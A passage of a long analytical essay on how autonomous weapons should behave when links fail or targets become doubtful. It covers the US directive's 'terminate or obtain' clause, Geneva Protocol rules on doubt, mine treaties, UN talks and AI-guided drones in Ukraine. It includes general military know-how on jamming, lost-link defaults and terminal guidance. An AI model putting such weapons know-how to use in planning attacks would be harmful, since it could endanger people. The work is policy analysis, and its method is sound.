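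The clause also has no rule for what happens if the weapon recovers. A gust might carry a drone out of its approved area, causing it to end the attack, only for it to return half a minute later with the same target in view. On a strict reading, a person must authorise another attack, but on a loose reading the drone may begin a new engagement immediately, which turns the abort into a short hold with no human involved. The directive leaves the choice to the weapon's designer, and two contractors could reasonably choose differently.

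### Safe states and testing

Engineers describe this behaviour as a set of states, such as searching, attacking, waiting for an operator or flying home. The drone's software sets the conditions for moving from one state to another. An abort moves the weapon to a state from which it cannot resume the attack by itself. A recovery rule is the condition for moving back.

The Department of Defense gives advice on the subject in its *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which includes states and modes in its safety analysis of uncrewed systems. Its precepts are recommendations for programme managers, designers and commanders, not meant to "dictate specific solutions". A programme may depart from a precept if it documents the engineering reasons, and the official responsible for accepting risk should review the result. The guide does not change Directive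 3000.09.

The guide lists the danger that an autonomous system might cause unintended harm to complete its mission, which is the main danger of continuing by default. The guide defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. That definition is standard in engineering but awkward for a ship's last-defence gun, which is safest in this sense when it is switched off. Engineers who count only the harm the gun itself can do will always choose to abort.

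The guide also allows the "control entity" that directs an uncrewed system to be either a person or software, but reserves the word "operator" for a person. A drone could therefore take routine orders from another computer, but it would still need an answer from a person to satisfy the directive's clause.

The directive's testing rules apply to every weapon it covers. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Any change made to a weapon after its first operational tests must be tested to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features. Testers must also identify any new operating states. If a change alters how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need a new operational test. An update that let a drone resume an attack by itself after an abort would presumably be such a change.

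The 2012 directive required testing for each new or revised state. Since 2023 this testing happens "as directed by" the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, so the safeguard depends on the Director's office having enough staff to direct it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

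Senior reviewers also have to check the "terminate or obtain" behaviour only once, before formal development, when they verify that the weapon is designed to behave this way. The list of things to verify before fielding, when there is a finished weapon to test, omits it. The general policy still applies then, and it applies even if the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the senior review for urgent military need. But a reviewer using the second list could approve a weapon without asking to see it abort.

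### Fifty seconds to ask

Asking an operator works only if the answer can arrive in time. The time available is the distance at which the system detects the threat, minus the distance at which a defensive shot stops being useful, divided by the threat's speed. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and is 25 kilometres away when the radar detects it will arrive in 83 seconds. If the ship's last useful launch comes when the missile is 10 kilometres away, the crew has

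(25,000 − 10,000) / 300 = 50 seconds

to detect, report, understand and decide. If the radar first detects the missile at 15 kilometres, as in the example in the first section, they have 17 seconds.

Suppose the radar takes 10 seconds to establish a track, the system takes 5 to send its question, and the operator takes 15 to understand it and 10 to decide and reply. That totals 40 seconds, which leaves 10 to spare. A single 20-second call to another ship would exceed that margin by 10 seconds.

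How reliable the answer must be depends on the stakes. Let q be the probability that a correct answer arrives in time, and suppose the weapon aborts if none does. As in the cost rule, p is the probability that the target is hostile, and W and M are the losses from a wrongful attack and a missed one. Asking costs lives only when the target is hostile and the answer comes too late, so its expected loss is p × (1 − q) × M. Firing without asking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × W. Asking is better when

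q > 1 − (1 − p) × W / (p × M).

If a missile threatens 60 sailors on a ship, a mistake threatens 2 aircrew, and there is a 50% chance that the target is hostile, the operator has to answer correctly and in time at least 97% of the time. If the mistake would instead kill 290 airline passengers and the crew is 90% sure that the target is hostile, the operator has to do so at least 46% of the time.

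The record of earlier crews suggests that 97% is unachievable. Nobody near Captain Rogers checked the airliner's altitude in the 20 to 30 seconds available, and the Gettysburg's superiors gave it no order for almost five minutes. All of these people were on duty, and most were already following events. Someone interrupted by a machine's question starts out knowing less about the situation and, as Hawley found with Patriot, needs time to catch up.

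The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it sets no specific time limit. Whether a weapon meets the definition depends on how long its operators take to respond. A programme can find this out only by timing them with realistic distractions and without warning, because operators who know that a question is coming will respond faster than they would in real use.

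A ship's commander can avoid the problem by setting wide limits in advance, such as letting the system engage anything fast and low from a given direction for the next hour. An approaching missile would then fall within the limits, so the clause would not apply. Aegis crews do something similar when they prepare their automatic settings before a fight. This lets people decide while they have time to think, but they give up the chance to use what they learn later, such as news that a friendly jet is returning.

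A munition with 40 minutes of fuel has 48 times as long as the ship to reach an operator. If it sends a request every minute and each has a 10% chance of getting through and bringing an answer, 30 requests give it a 96% chance of at least one reply, assuming the attempts are independent. If one jammer covers the whole area, the thirtieth request will probably fail for the same reason as the first, and the munition will have used most of its fuel. Even then, waiting does little harm beyond using fuel and risking that the target moves away. "Terminate or obtain" is therefore a workable rule for such a weapon, but it is workable for a ship's last line of defence only if the limits are wide enough that the system seldom has to ask.

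### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September. Three months later there seemed to be no public report of a new version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publicity. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, so legislators could know of an update before the public does. The 2023 wording is the latest that outsiders can check, so they cannot tell whether the clause has changed.

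The memorandum does not mention the clause, but the new directive must be consistent with it. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". A weapon that keeps attacking accurately in unexpected fog is robust in this desirable sense. But a contractor could also cite the definition to justify a weapon that continues its attack outside the limits its commander set, which the clause forbids. The new directive could prevent this by distinguishing conditions the designers did not foresee from limits a commander imposed. The memorandum also defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An operator who has lost contact with a drone can do neither, so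 the only remaining control is a default built in beforehand.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary in June with concerns about a rapid update to the directive. Gallego (2026) credits the existing procedures with keeping weapons within geographic limits and allowing for termination, and asks what would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. The worry is reasonable, because changing "obtain" back to "seek" would look like a minor edit but would again allow a weapon to continue without an answer from the operator.

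Congress has considered writing its own rules. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would require fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control when an enemy jams or spoofs an autonomous weapon or its performance degrades. It would also require independent testers to attack each unsupervised weapon's vulnerabilities under jamming and communications failure, and operators to prove regularly that they can still identify targets by hand. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, approved on 10 June, includes a similar requirement for manual control. Liang reported in the summer that it faced an uncertain path through Congress. The House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive and leaves more of the detail to the department.

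The testing and training provisions would fill gaps. The manual-control requirement is weaker than it looks, since it applies only as far as practicable and "when appropriate given system design". It also doesn't help in the hardest case, a jammed link, because the operator cannot take manual control of the drone and Kelly's bill does not specify what the drone should do instead. The existing clause is clearer on this point, because it requires a weapon that has passed its limits and cannot get an answer from an operator to end the attack.

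## The law on doubtful targets and on weapons that escape control

Directive 3000.09 is one country's policy, and its clause on ending attacks never mentions doubt about a target. The main treaty on how armies may fight does address such doubt. States added Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, and more than 170 of them have joined it. Three of its articles matter to a weapon that becomes unsure:

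- Article 50: if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, attackers must treat that person as one.
- Article 52: if there is doubt about whether something "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a house or a school, is helping the enemy's military action, attackers must presume that it is not.
- Article 57: attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

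The United States, Israel, Iran and Turkey have not joined the Protocol. Parts of it still bind them as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them obligatory, but these four states do not all agree that the presumption is one of those parts.

### How much doubt is enough

The Protocol gives no figure for how much doubt counts. If any doubt counted, almost no attack would be lawful, because soldiers are rarely certain. When Britain joined in 1998, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect troops. In 2003, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker in the same position could reasonably have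 believed that the victim was a combatant. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, similarly writes in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that the law does not require attackers to be certain, only to make reasonable judgments in good faith on the information they have or should have.

Scholars disagree about whether the required level of confidence should depend on the stakes. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argued in 2019 that the level depends on the context, including what the attacker stands to gain. Their view is close to the cost rule in the first section and has the same weakness, because an attacker who values winning highly enough can justify shooting at very doubtful targets. The cost rule allowed a ship to fire if there was at least a 3% chance that it faced a missile rather than an aircraft with two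 people on board. If those two people were civilians in a light aircraft, the tribunal's test would forbid the shot, because a 3% suspicion is not a reasonable belief that the target is military.

The American position used to be the furthest from the Protocol. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, first published in 2015, stated that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists". In doubtful cases, commanders could act on the information they had, but not on hypothetical or speculative grounds. Critics such as the law professor Adil Haque argued that the manual had the law wrong. Under the July 2023 revision, commanders must instead presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

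The change may affect fewer attacks than it seems. Suppose a drone's software estimates a 60% chance that a truck is carrying ammunition. The old manual let a commander act on that estimate, and the new one might too, because 60% arguably "indicates" a military objective. The revision clearly protects a truck the commander knows nothing about, but the old ban on speculative attacks probably did so already. The revision mainly helps by making the attacker point to evidence for attacking, instead of leaving a critic to find evidence against it.

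### Cancel or suspend

Article 57 requires an attack to be cancelled (an abort) or suspended (a hold) when something "becomes apparent", which is a stronger condition than doubt. If dust hides a truck and a drone's confidence falls from 95% to 60%, the drop shows only that the drone can no longer see well. That does not meet the condition, so Article 57 does not make abort or hold the legal default for doubt.

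The presumption fills some of this gap. Once the doubt is serious, attackers must treat the truck as civilian, and it would be odd if they could let an attack on it continue because it had already begun. On this reading, the law requires attackers to hold when doubt becomes serious and lets them resume if better evidence arrives. It does not require an abort, and it sets no time limit. The reading works less well for a tank, which is not normally a civilian object. If the drone is unsure whether its target is a tank or a bus, lawyers can argue about whether Article 52 applies, although the duty to verify certainly does.

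These duties fall on people, which makes them harder to apply to weapons that nobody is watching. The *GGE on LAWS's Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), states that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". If a drone with no link to its operator calculates that its target is probably a bus, that fact is not apparent to anyone who could act on it. A commander might say that cancelling the attack was not feasible. A critic would answer that it was infeasible only because the commander had launched a weapon that could neither stop itself nor receive an order to stop. I think most readers will agree that the critic has the better argument if a weapon that could do either was available, but the Protocol does not settle the question.

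Trumbull would deal with most of the doubt before launch. He imagines a drone that hunts armoured vehicles. In tests, it recognises 99% of them but also mistakes one in ten school buses for an armoured vehicle. He would fly it at night, when the buses are empty, and keep it 500 feet away from schools, where the buses are parked.

Where the drone meets equal numbers of armoured vehicles and buses, about 91% of the vehicles it identifies as targets are armoured. That falls to 33% in a town with twenty buses for every armoured vehicle, and rises to 99.5% where armoured vehicles outnumber buses by twenty to one. The drone is equally good at recognising vehicles in all three places, so a commander who chooses the place and hour well can reduce doubt more than a somewhat better camera would.

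But Trumbull's precautions require the commander to know about the buses, so they do nothing about a confusion that testers never found. He points out that circumstances can also change while an ordinary long-range missile is in flight, but such a flight usually lasts minutes or a few hours. His own example of a risky deployment is a weapon that searches 100 square miles for 24 hours. The longer a weapon searches, the more it needs a rule for doubt that arises after launch.

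### Unidentified aircraft and self-defence

The Protocol's rules on attacks were written mainly to protect civilians on land. Article 49 otherwise leaves the existing law on fighting at sea and in the air unchanged. For such fighting, Article 57 requires only "all reasonable precautions", which is slightly less demanding than "everything feasible", according to the Red Cross's commentary.

The presumption in Article 52 is also hard to apply to an unknown aircraft. It protects objects that are normally civilian when there is doubt about how someone is using them, but a crew looking at a radar track does not know whether the object is normally civilian. The 2023 American manual avoids this difficulty because its presumption covers all objects. That presumption would probably still not have saved Iran Air Flight 655, because the Vincennes's captain had false information indicating that the aircraft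 was a fighter.

Two groups of experts have tried to fill the gap with non-binding manuals. The San Remo Manual of 1994, on war at sea, extends the presumption to civilian ships and aircraft that are normally exempt from attack. A manual on air warfare, published by a Harvard programme in 2009, lists the evidence an attacker should consider before shooting at an aircraft, including its radio replies, electronic emissions, height, speed and track. If the crew of the Vincennes had followed such a list, they would have had to check the aircraft's height.

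The presumption also protects only civilians, which limits its relevance to the record of automated air defence. The crews of the Tornado, the F/A-18 and the Gettysburg's Super Hornet were military personnel on the shooter's own side. The law of war gave the people who shot at them no reason to hold, so the crews had only their own forces' procedures to protect them.

Claiming self-defence, as crews at sea often do, does not cancel the duty to verify during a war, but it leaves less time in which checking is feasible. Afterwards, doubt can count against the state that fired. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the International Court of Justice considered American attacks on Iranian platforms in the Gulf. The United States had justified them partly by citing a mine that damaged the frigate Samuel B. Roberts. The court put the burden of proof on the United States and found the evidence that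 Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The ruling suggests that a state cannot treat an unresolved doubt as proof that it was under attack. It offers little guidance for a crew with a minute to decide, because the judges had years to weigh the evidence and the case concerned planned retaliation.

### Mines and torpedoes

States have set much more exact defaults for weapons that cannot judge anything. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid sea mines, some of which drifted away. China's delegates told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that leftover mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese sailors and fishermen. The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, which covers mines that explode when a ship touches them. In 1996 states also agreed on limits for land mines, in an amended protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts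 particular kinds of weapon. The protocol's strictest numerical limits apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance.

| Weapon | What triggers the default | What must then happen |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mine (1907) | The person who laid it loses control of it | It becomes harmless within an hour |
| Anchored contact mine (1907) | It breaks loose from its mooring | It becomes harmless at once |
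| Torpedo (1907) | It misses its target | It becomes harmless |
| Scattered anti-personnel mine (1996) | 30 days pass | At least 90% have destroyed themselves |
| The same mine (1996) | 120 days pass | No more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine |

All of these are aborts triggered by physical events or the passage of time, and an inspector can test for those triggers. None depends on the weapon's estimate of what it is about to hit, so a badly calibrated sensor cannot prevent them.

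The 1996 rule also requires each mine to have a back-up to the mechanism that blows it up. The back-up is a part, such as a battery, that runs down irreversibly and leaves the mine unable to work. If armies scatter 10,000 of these mines, the rule allows up to 1,000 to be intact after a month, but no more than 10 to still work after four months. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up can fail in at most one of every hundred mines that did not destroy themselves. Independence is plausible because a battery drains whether or not the self-destruct timer worked.

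The standard is also testable. To be 95% confident that fewer than one mine in a thousand would still work, testers would need to check about 3,000 mines and find none that still worked. Such a test is expensive but possible, unlike the three million encounters that the Patriot standard discussed earlier would have required.

For a drone, the nearest equivalents of these triggers are losing its link, leaving the approved area, losing its target and exceeding its time limit. A rule modelled on the 1907 convention might require a drone to disarm within a set time of losing contact with its operator. The drained battery could serve as a back-up, provided the warhead was also safe once it hit the ground.

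The comparison between drifting mines and drones that lose their link is imperfect. A contact mine sinks a fishing boat as readily as a warship, so nothing of value is lost when a drifting mine becomes harmless. A drone with a good view of a missile launcher may still have the correct target after its link fails, and disarming it could lose the chance to destroy the launcher. An enemy can also break the link deliberately, so a rule requiring the drone to abort would give the enemy a defence against it. Minesweepers already exploit the rule on moorings this way by cutting the cable, since a lawful mine should then be harmless.

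A more serious objection is that these rules don't address mines that work as intended. A scattered mine can lawfully kill a child on its tenth day, and an anchored mine may stay armed for months if it stays in place. The 1907 convention asks states only to do their "utmost" to make anchored mines harmless after a limited time. A drone that followed similar rules could still attack a bus inside its area, before its deadline, with its radio working. The mine rules are a good model for ending an engagement, but they don't help with identifying targets. Many states decided that the rules were not enough even for mines, and in 1997 agreed to ban anti-personnel mines altogether, including those that destroy themselves.

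### Strict control unless states agree otherwise

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, propose to put the default in the law instead of the weapon. They sort human control into five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects targets and a person must approve each one.
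4. A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto it.
5. A program selects and attacks with no one involved after activation.

Every weapon would have to operate at one of the first two levels unless states had agreed on an exception for its type and use. An exception would depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Defences that shoot only at objects such as shells and missiles could operate at level 4. Strikes on targets that planners had already chosen could operate at level 3, with an operator confirming that nothing had changed. The ability to loiter, learn or fly in a swarm would be a reason for stricter control. Level 5 would be ruled out except for attacks so narrowly confined in time and space that the operator had in effect chosen the target.

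If the operator is silent, the weapon holds at the first three levels and continues at the fourth, so the proposal would make holding the legal default and allow continuing by permission. Amoroso and Tamburrini justify the proposal by arguing that people are needed to catch errors that the machine cannot, to answer for crimes, and to make sure that a moral agent takes decisions about life and death. Because it is hard to predict how a weapon will behave in a cluttered battlefield, they would require whoever wants less human control to justify it.

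The British Brimstone missile is a useful precedent for the stricter default. An early version searched for targets by itself inside an area set by its operator. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser. The Royal Air Force accepted the stricter default even under pressure, at least against an enemy with no air force and little ability to jam.

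The military reply is that the important judgment can come earlier. Trumbull argues that commanders exercise judgment when they set a weapon's targets, hours and area, and that some weapons are valuable because they work without communications. In a United Nations transcript, Israel's delegate makes a stronger version of the argument, saying that once the people planning an attack have determined the specific target, a human has already made "the critical targeting judgment". This is persuasive for a missile that flies for two minutes but weak for a weapon that arrives hours later, because the duty to cancel exists to deal with what people learn after they have made that judgment.

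The exception for missile defence is flawed because it assumes that the system has correctly identified its target as a missile. The Patriot battery that killed Lieutenant White would have qualified for the exception, since it was in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles. A better exception would also require evidence about how often the system mistakes aircraft for missiles.

The proposal also depends on states agreeing to the default before they can negotiate exceptions to it. So far they have not come close.

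### The United Nations talks

Under the December 2025 draft by the CCW's group of government experts on autonomous weapons, states "should" ensure that such weapons can be deactivated "in a timely manner and/or" have mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. These terms come from the 1996 mines protocol, but the draft has no equivalent of the protocol's 30-day and 1-in-1,000 limits, and it names no event that must trigger deactivation. The "and/or" would let a state rely on a radio command alone, which is useless once the link fails.

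The draft has no clause on suspending an attack when a target becomes doubtful. But it requires compliance with existing law, including the duty to take precautions, so states that have joined Additional Protocol I would still have a duty to cancel or suspend the attack. The draft would also have states limit a weapon's targets, duration, area and number of attacks, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters. These measures would limit the reach of a weapon's mistakes, but they don't specify what it should do when unsure.

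UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists further drafts from June, July and September 2026, so the wording on deactivation may have changed. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report affirms the need for human control and judgment, but Russia and the United States insisted on weakening it. The cuts included references to predictability and reliability, which came closest to requiring that a weapon's confidence reflect how likely it is to be right. Human Rights Watch does not list deactivation among the cuts, which is some evidence that the measure survived.

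The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by its operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) observes that the word "capable" makes this broad. A drone that normally waits for approval but can choose its own targets after losing its link would seem to be included, even if the link never fails. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair confirmed that a system's capability matters, regardless of its designer's purpose. The chair also explained an exclusion for a specific group of targets that people have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. A missile sent against one identified column of tanks may therefore fall outside the measures on deactivation, although it too can lose sight of the column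 and detect a line of buses instead.

States disagree about what human control would require. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the United States rejected the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Turkey accepted the September report on the understanding that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants to go further than the report, and recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. That would remove most doubt about how someone is using an object, which is the kind Article 52 addresses, but a weapon could still mistake a bus for a tank.

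The CCW's members met in November to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries proposed negotiating a treaty, and by Human Rights Watch's count in September, a majority of the convention's parties supported negotiations. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" or a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both had been removed by half past three in the morning on the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for such a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome. On 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules.

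Løvold concludes that states wanting a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Supporters of the mine ban did that after the 1996 protocol disappointed them, and within about 18 months they had a treaty, though the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

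## Drones that lose their radio link: return, wait or attack

Drone makers chose default actions long before diplomats argued over them, because radio links also fail in peacetime, such as when a hill blocks the signal or an antenna breaks. The aircraft still needs somewhere to go, so crews load a lost-link procedure before take-off, which starts once the drone has received nothing from its operator for a set time.

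When the RQ-7B Shadow, an American surveillance drone, loses its radio link, it holds for a limited time and then aborts. Under the undated *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, it waits 15 seconds for the link to return, then flies straight to a point its crew chose in advance and circles there. If an hour passes without contact, it stops its engine and comes down by parachute. This works well in airspace reserved for the drone, but over a battlefield an hour of circling would make it an easy target.

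Smaller drones offer similar choices. The operator of a Skydio drone can decide before a flight whether it should hover or return when the connection fails, how long it should wait first, and whether it should land when it gets back. It can also climb before returning, and extra height often restores a link that the ground has blocked. Over flat ground, the longest possible radio path in kilometres is roughly

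4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. If the pilot's antenna is 2 metres up and the drone is 20 kilometres away, they lose contact when the drone descends below about 12 metres. Hills make this happen sooner. An attacking drone usually has to descend, so it can lose its pilot in the last seconds even if nobody is jamming it.

Lost-link procedures vary between makers and operators. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a project with the research organisation MITRE, noted that this variation makes it harder for air traffic controllers to predict where a drone that has lost its link will go.

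A drone that loses its link may not return. On 13 September 2009, controllers lost contact with an armed American MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan, and it kept flying towards the border with Tajikistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* reports that an American fighter destroyed its engine with a missile, and that the controller then regained control at the last minute. The drone hit a mountainside. There were no reports of civilian injuries, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. People recognised the failure in time to send another aircraft, but they would not have time to do so if a small attack drone failed a few seconds from its target. A drone also needs accurate navigation to fly home, and an enemy may be able to corrupt its navigation data. Iran said it captured an American RQ-170 this way in 2011.

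### Weapons that cannot go home

A missile can't return, so its designers must decide what it does if it finds no target. The early version of Britain's Brimstone, which searched for vehicles by itself, was designed to destroy itself if it found none. A briefing to the Precision Strike Association (2006) lists the data that a crew enters for each mission: the target's position and the distances at which the missile starts searching, stops searching and destroys itself. According to Army Technology, the crew can delay the search until the missile has passed a chosen point, to limit harm to anything short of that point.

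Brimstone's default is an abort triggered by distance. When it aborts, the attacker loses one missile and possibly the chance to hit the target. Like the rules for drifting mines, this default does not depend on how the weapon identifies objects, so it does not stop the missile from attacking a bus that it misidentifies as a tank.

Munitions that can circle have more options. Israel Aerospace Industries' brochure *HAROP* (2025) describes one that a remote human supervises and that "may be aborted if required", though the abort order needs a working radio link. The company's *HARPY NG* (2025) describes a "fully autonomous" weapon that searches for enemy radars and attacks them. The Harpy needs no operator after launch, so jamming an operator's signal cannot stop it. It continues on every flight, within whatever limits its crew set beforehand.

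### Why designers in Ukraine chose to continue

Most attack drones in Ukraine are much simpler. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into a target while watching live video from its camera. The pilot needs the link most in the last few seconds, which is also when the enemy is most likely to break it.

Both armies in Ukraine jam drones' radio links. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at an illustrative speed of 25 metres per second crosses 300 metres in 12 seconds. If it returned home by default on losing its link, it would turn back from every protected target just before reaching it. Macaulay's *In the era of precise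 mass, FPVs are outgrowing the pilot* (2026) puts losses of manually flown FPVs at roughly nine in ten in areas of heavy jamming. An FPV often costs less than $500, so the main loss from an abort is the missed target.

Designers responded by having an onboard computer take over the last part of the pilot's job. The pilot finds the target on the video and marks it, usually from outside the jammer's range. The computer then tracks the target's image from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the radio link is lost. One widely used system, VGI-9, can also hold the drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed zone so that the pilot can take over again on the far side.

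Holding a course takes much less capability than following a target. If a car drives off, a drone on a fixed heading hits the place where the car was, while a drone that tracks the car's image turns to follow it. The two can look alike on video. When early clips of "automated" Ukrainian drones appeared in 2024, The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability* judged the claims somewhat overblown, since an autopilot keeping the drone on course might explain the footage.

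The technology has since spread. Trench Art dates its large-scale use on FPVs to 2025 and on longer-range, fixed-wing drones to 2026. In September 2026 a defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting.

### How often guided drones hit

The best-known figures come from the CSIS study, whose interviewees in the Ukrainian armed forces and industry said that guidance raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Euromaidan Press's *Reuters: Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems to help its drones hit targets* reports that in 2024 a Ukrainian official forecast a similar increase. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose software takes over for the last 500 metres, makes a less precise claim in Litnarovych's *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone*.

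| Source | Without guidance | With guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euromaidan Press | 30–50%; as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | One official's forecast |
| CSIS | 10–20%; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | 70–80% | Interviews with soldiers and companies |
| Litnarovych | – | 2 to 5 times better | The maker's claim |

None of these figures comes from a controlled trial, and some of the people who supplied them sell the systems, so I would trust the direction of the change more than its size. Its size also depends on the pilot. A 75% hit rate is five times that of a typical pilot, who hits 15% of the time, but a little less than double that of a pilot who already hits 40%.

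The hit rate also depends on which flights people count. Guidance begins only once the pilot has marked a target, so it doesn't help a drone that the enemy jams on the way there. If 60% of drones get close enough to lock on and 75% of those hit, then 45% of all the drones hit. This may explain some of the gap between the CSIS figures and pilots' complaints. Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko, in *Robot war is delayed* (2025), found that Ukrainian systems did very well on test ranges but had mixed results in combat. One operator told them that under jamming a drone may never reach its target, although guidance did help when terrain or the horizon cut the link. A manufacturer said the cameras were too poor to recognise targets at 500 metres. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade called the technology "raw, unfinished" and told Euromaidan Press that it struggled with vehicles on rough ground.

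Those complaints predate the widespread use of 2026, and some of the faults have probably become less serious. Another problem is that a hit rate does not measure whether the pilot chose the right target. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot describes a 20-kilometre strike that would have been impossible without guidance. The reporters call the target "what appeared to be a Russian tank". If it was a decoy, the attack failed even though the guidance worked.

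Ukraine also avoids much of the choice between defaults by keeping the link. Some of its drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported in September 2026 that fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones the National Guard used, up from about a fifth. The operator can watch until impact and call off the attack. But cables snag, can lead the enemy back to the pilot and limit the range, which one manufacturer put at 10 to 20 kilometres. These drones still need a default in case the cable breaks.

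### When the target disappears from view

Once a drone loses its radio link, it relies mainly on its camera for information about its target, and smoke, trees or a sharp turn can make the camera lose sight of it. FLIR's *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones*, a page by an American maker of cameras and guidance software, describes the older systems as all-or-nothing. After locking on, the drone continues its attack until it hits something or loses the track, with little ability to reassess the attack. The cheapest modules, at $100 or less, lose the track easily when something hides the target.

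FLIR is selling a replacement, so it has reason to stress its rivals' weaknesses. Its design repeatedly checks the quality of the track, the drone's navigation and the limits on the mission, and the drone can break off if these no longer meet the conditions for an attack. FLIR calls this an "abort", but the drone may then circle, reposition and attack again, so it is a hold in the sense used here. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) similarly advertises "abort and re-attack". As with the gap in the American directive on recovery, it matters a lot whether an operator or the software authorises the second attack.

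Software that finds a target again after losing it has to decide whether the second vehicle is the first one. Suppose a truck drives behind some trees and a similar truck comes out ten seconds later. From the traffic on that road, there is a 50% chance that it is the same truck. The software accepts the right truck 95% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. If it reports a match, the probability that this is the original truck is

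0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 83%.

The rule in the first section set a threshold of 95% for a planned strike near civilians, so a match of this quality would not justify resuming the strike. The same match would be enough on an empty road with no other trucks.

### Finishing an attack and starting another

People use "continuing the mission" to describe both a drone that follows the truck its pilot marked and one that loses the truck and looks for something else to hit, but the two carry very different risks. A drone that attacks the marked truck is carrying out a human decision, and a person has at least seen the target. If the drone chooses a new target, software alone identifies it, when nobody can correct a mistake.

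In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that Russian and Ukrainian drones still needed an operator to identify a target. Ukraine's stated policy is that a human must decide on any strike, but the equipment can increasingly do more than that policy allows. Ukraine's defence ministry, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), says its long-range drones switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach and identify military equipment on live video. Janes reports that the Hornet's tracking system can detect and engage targets by itself. A system with those abilities could confirm a target already chosen or pick a new one, and an observer cannot tell from the hardware which it is doing.

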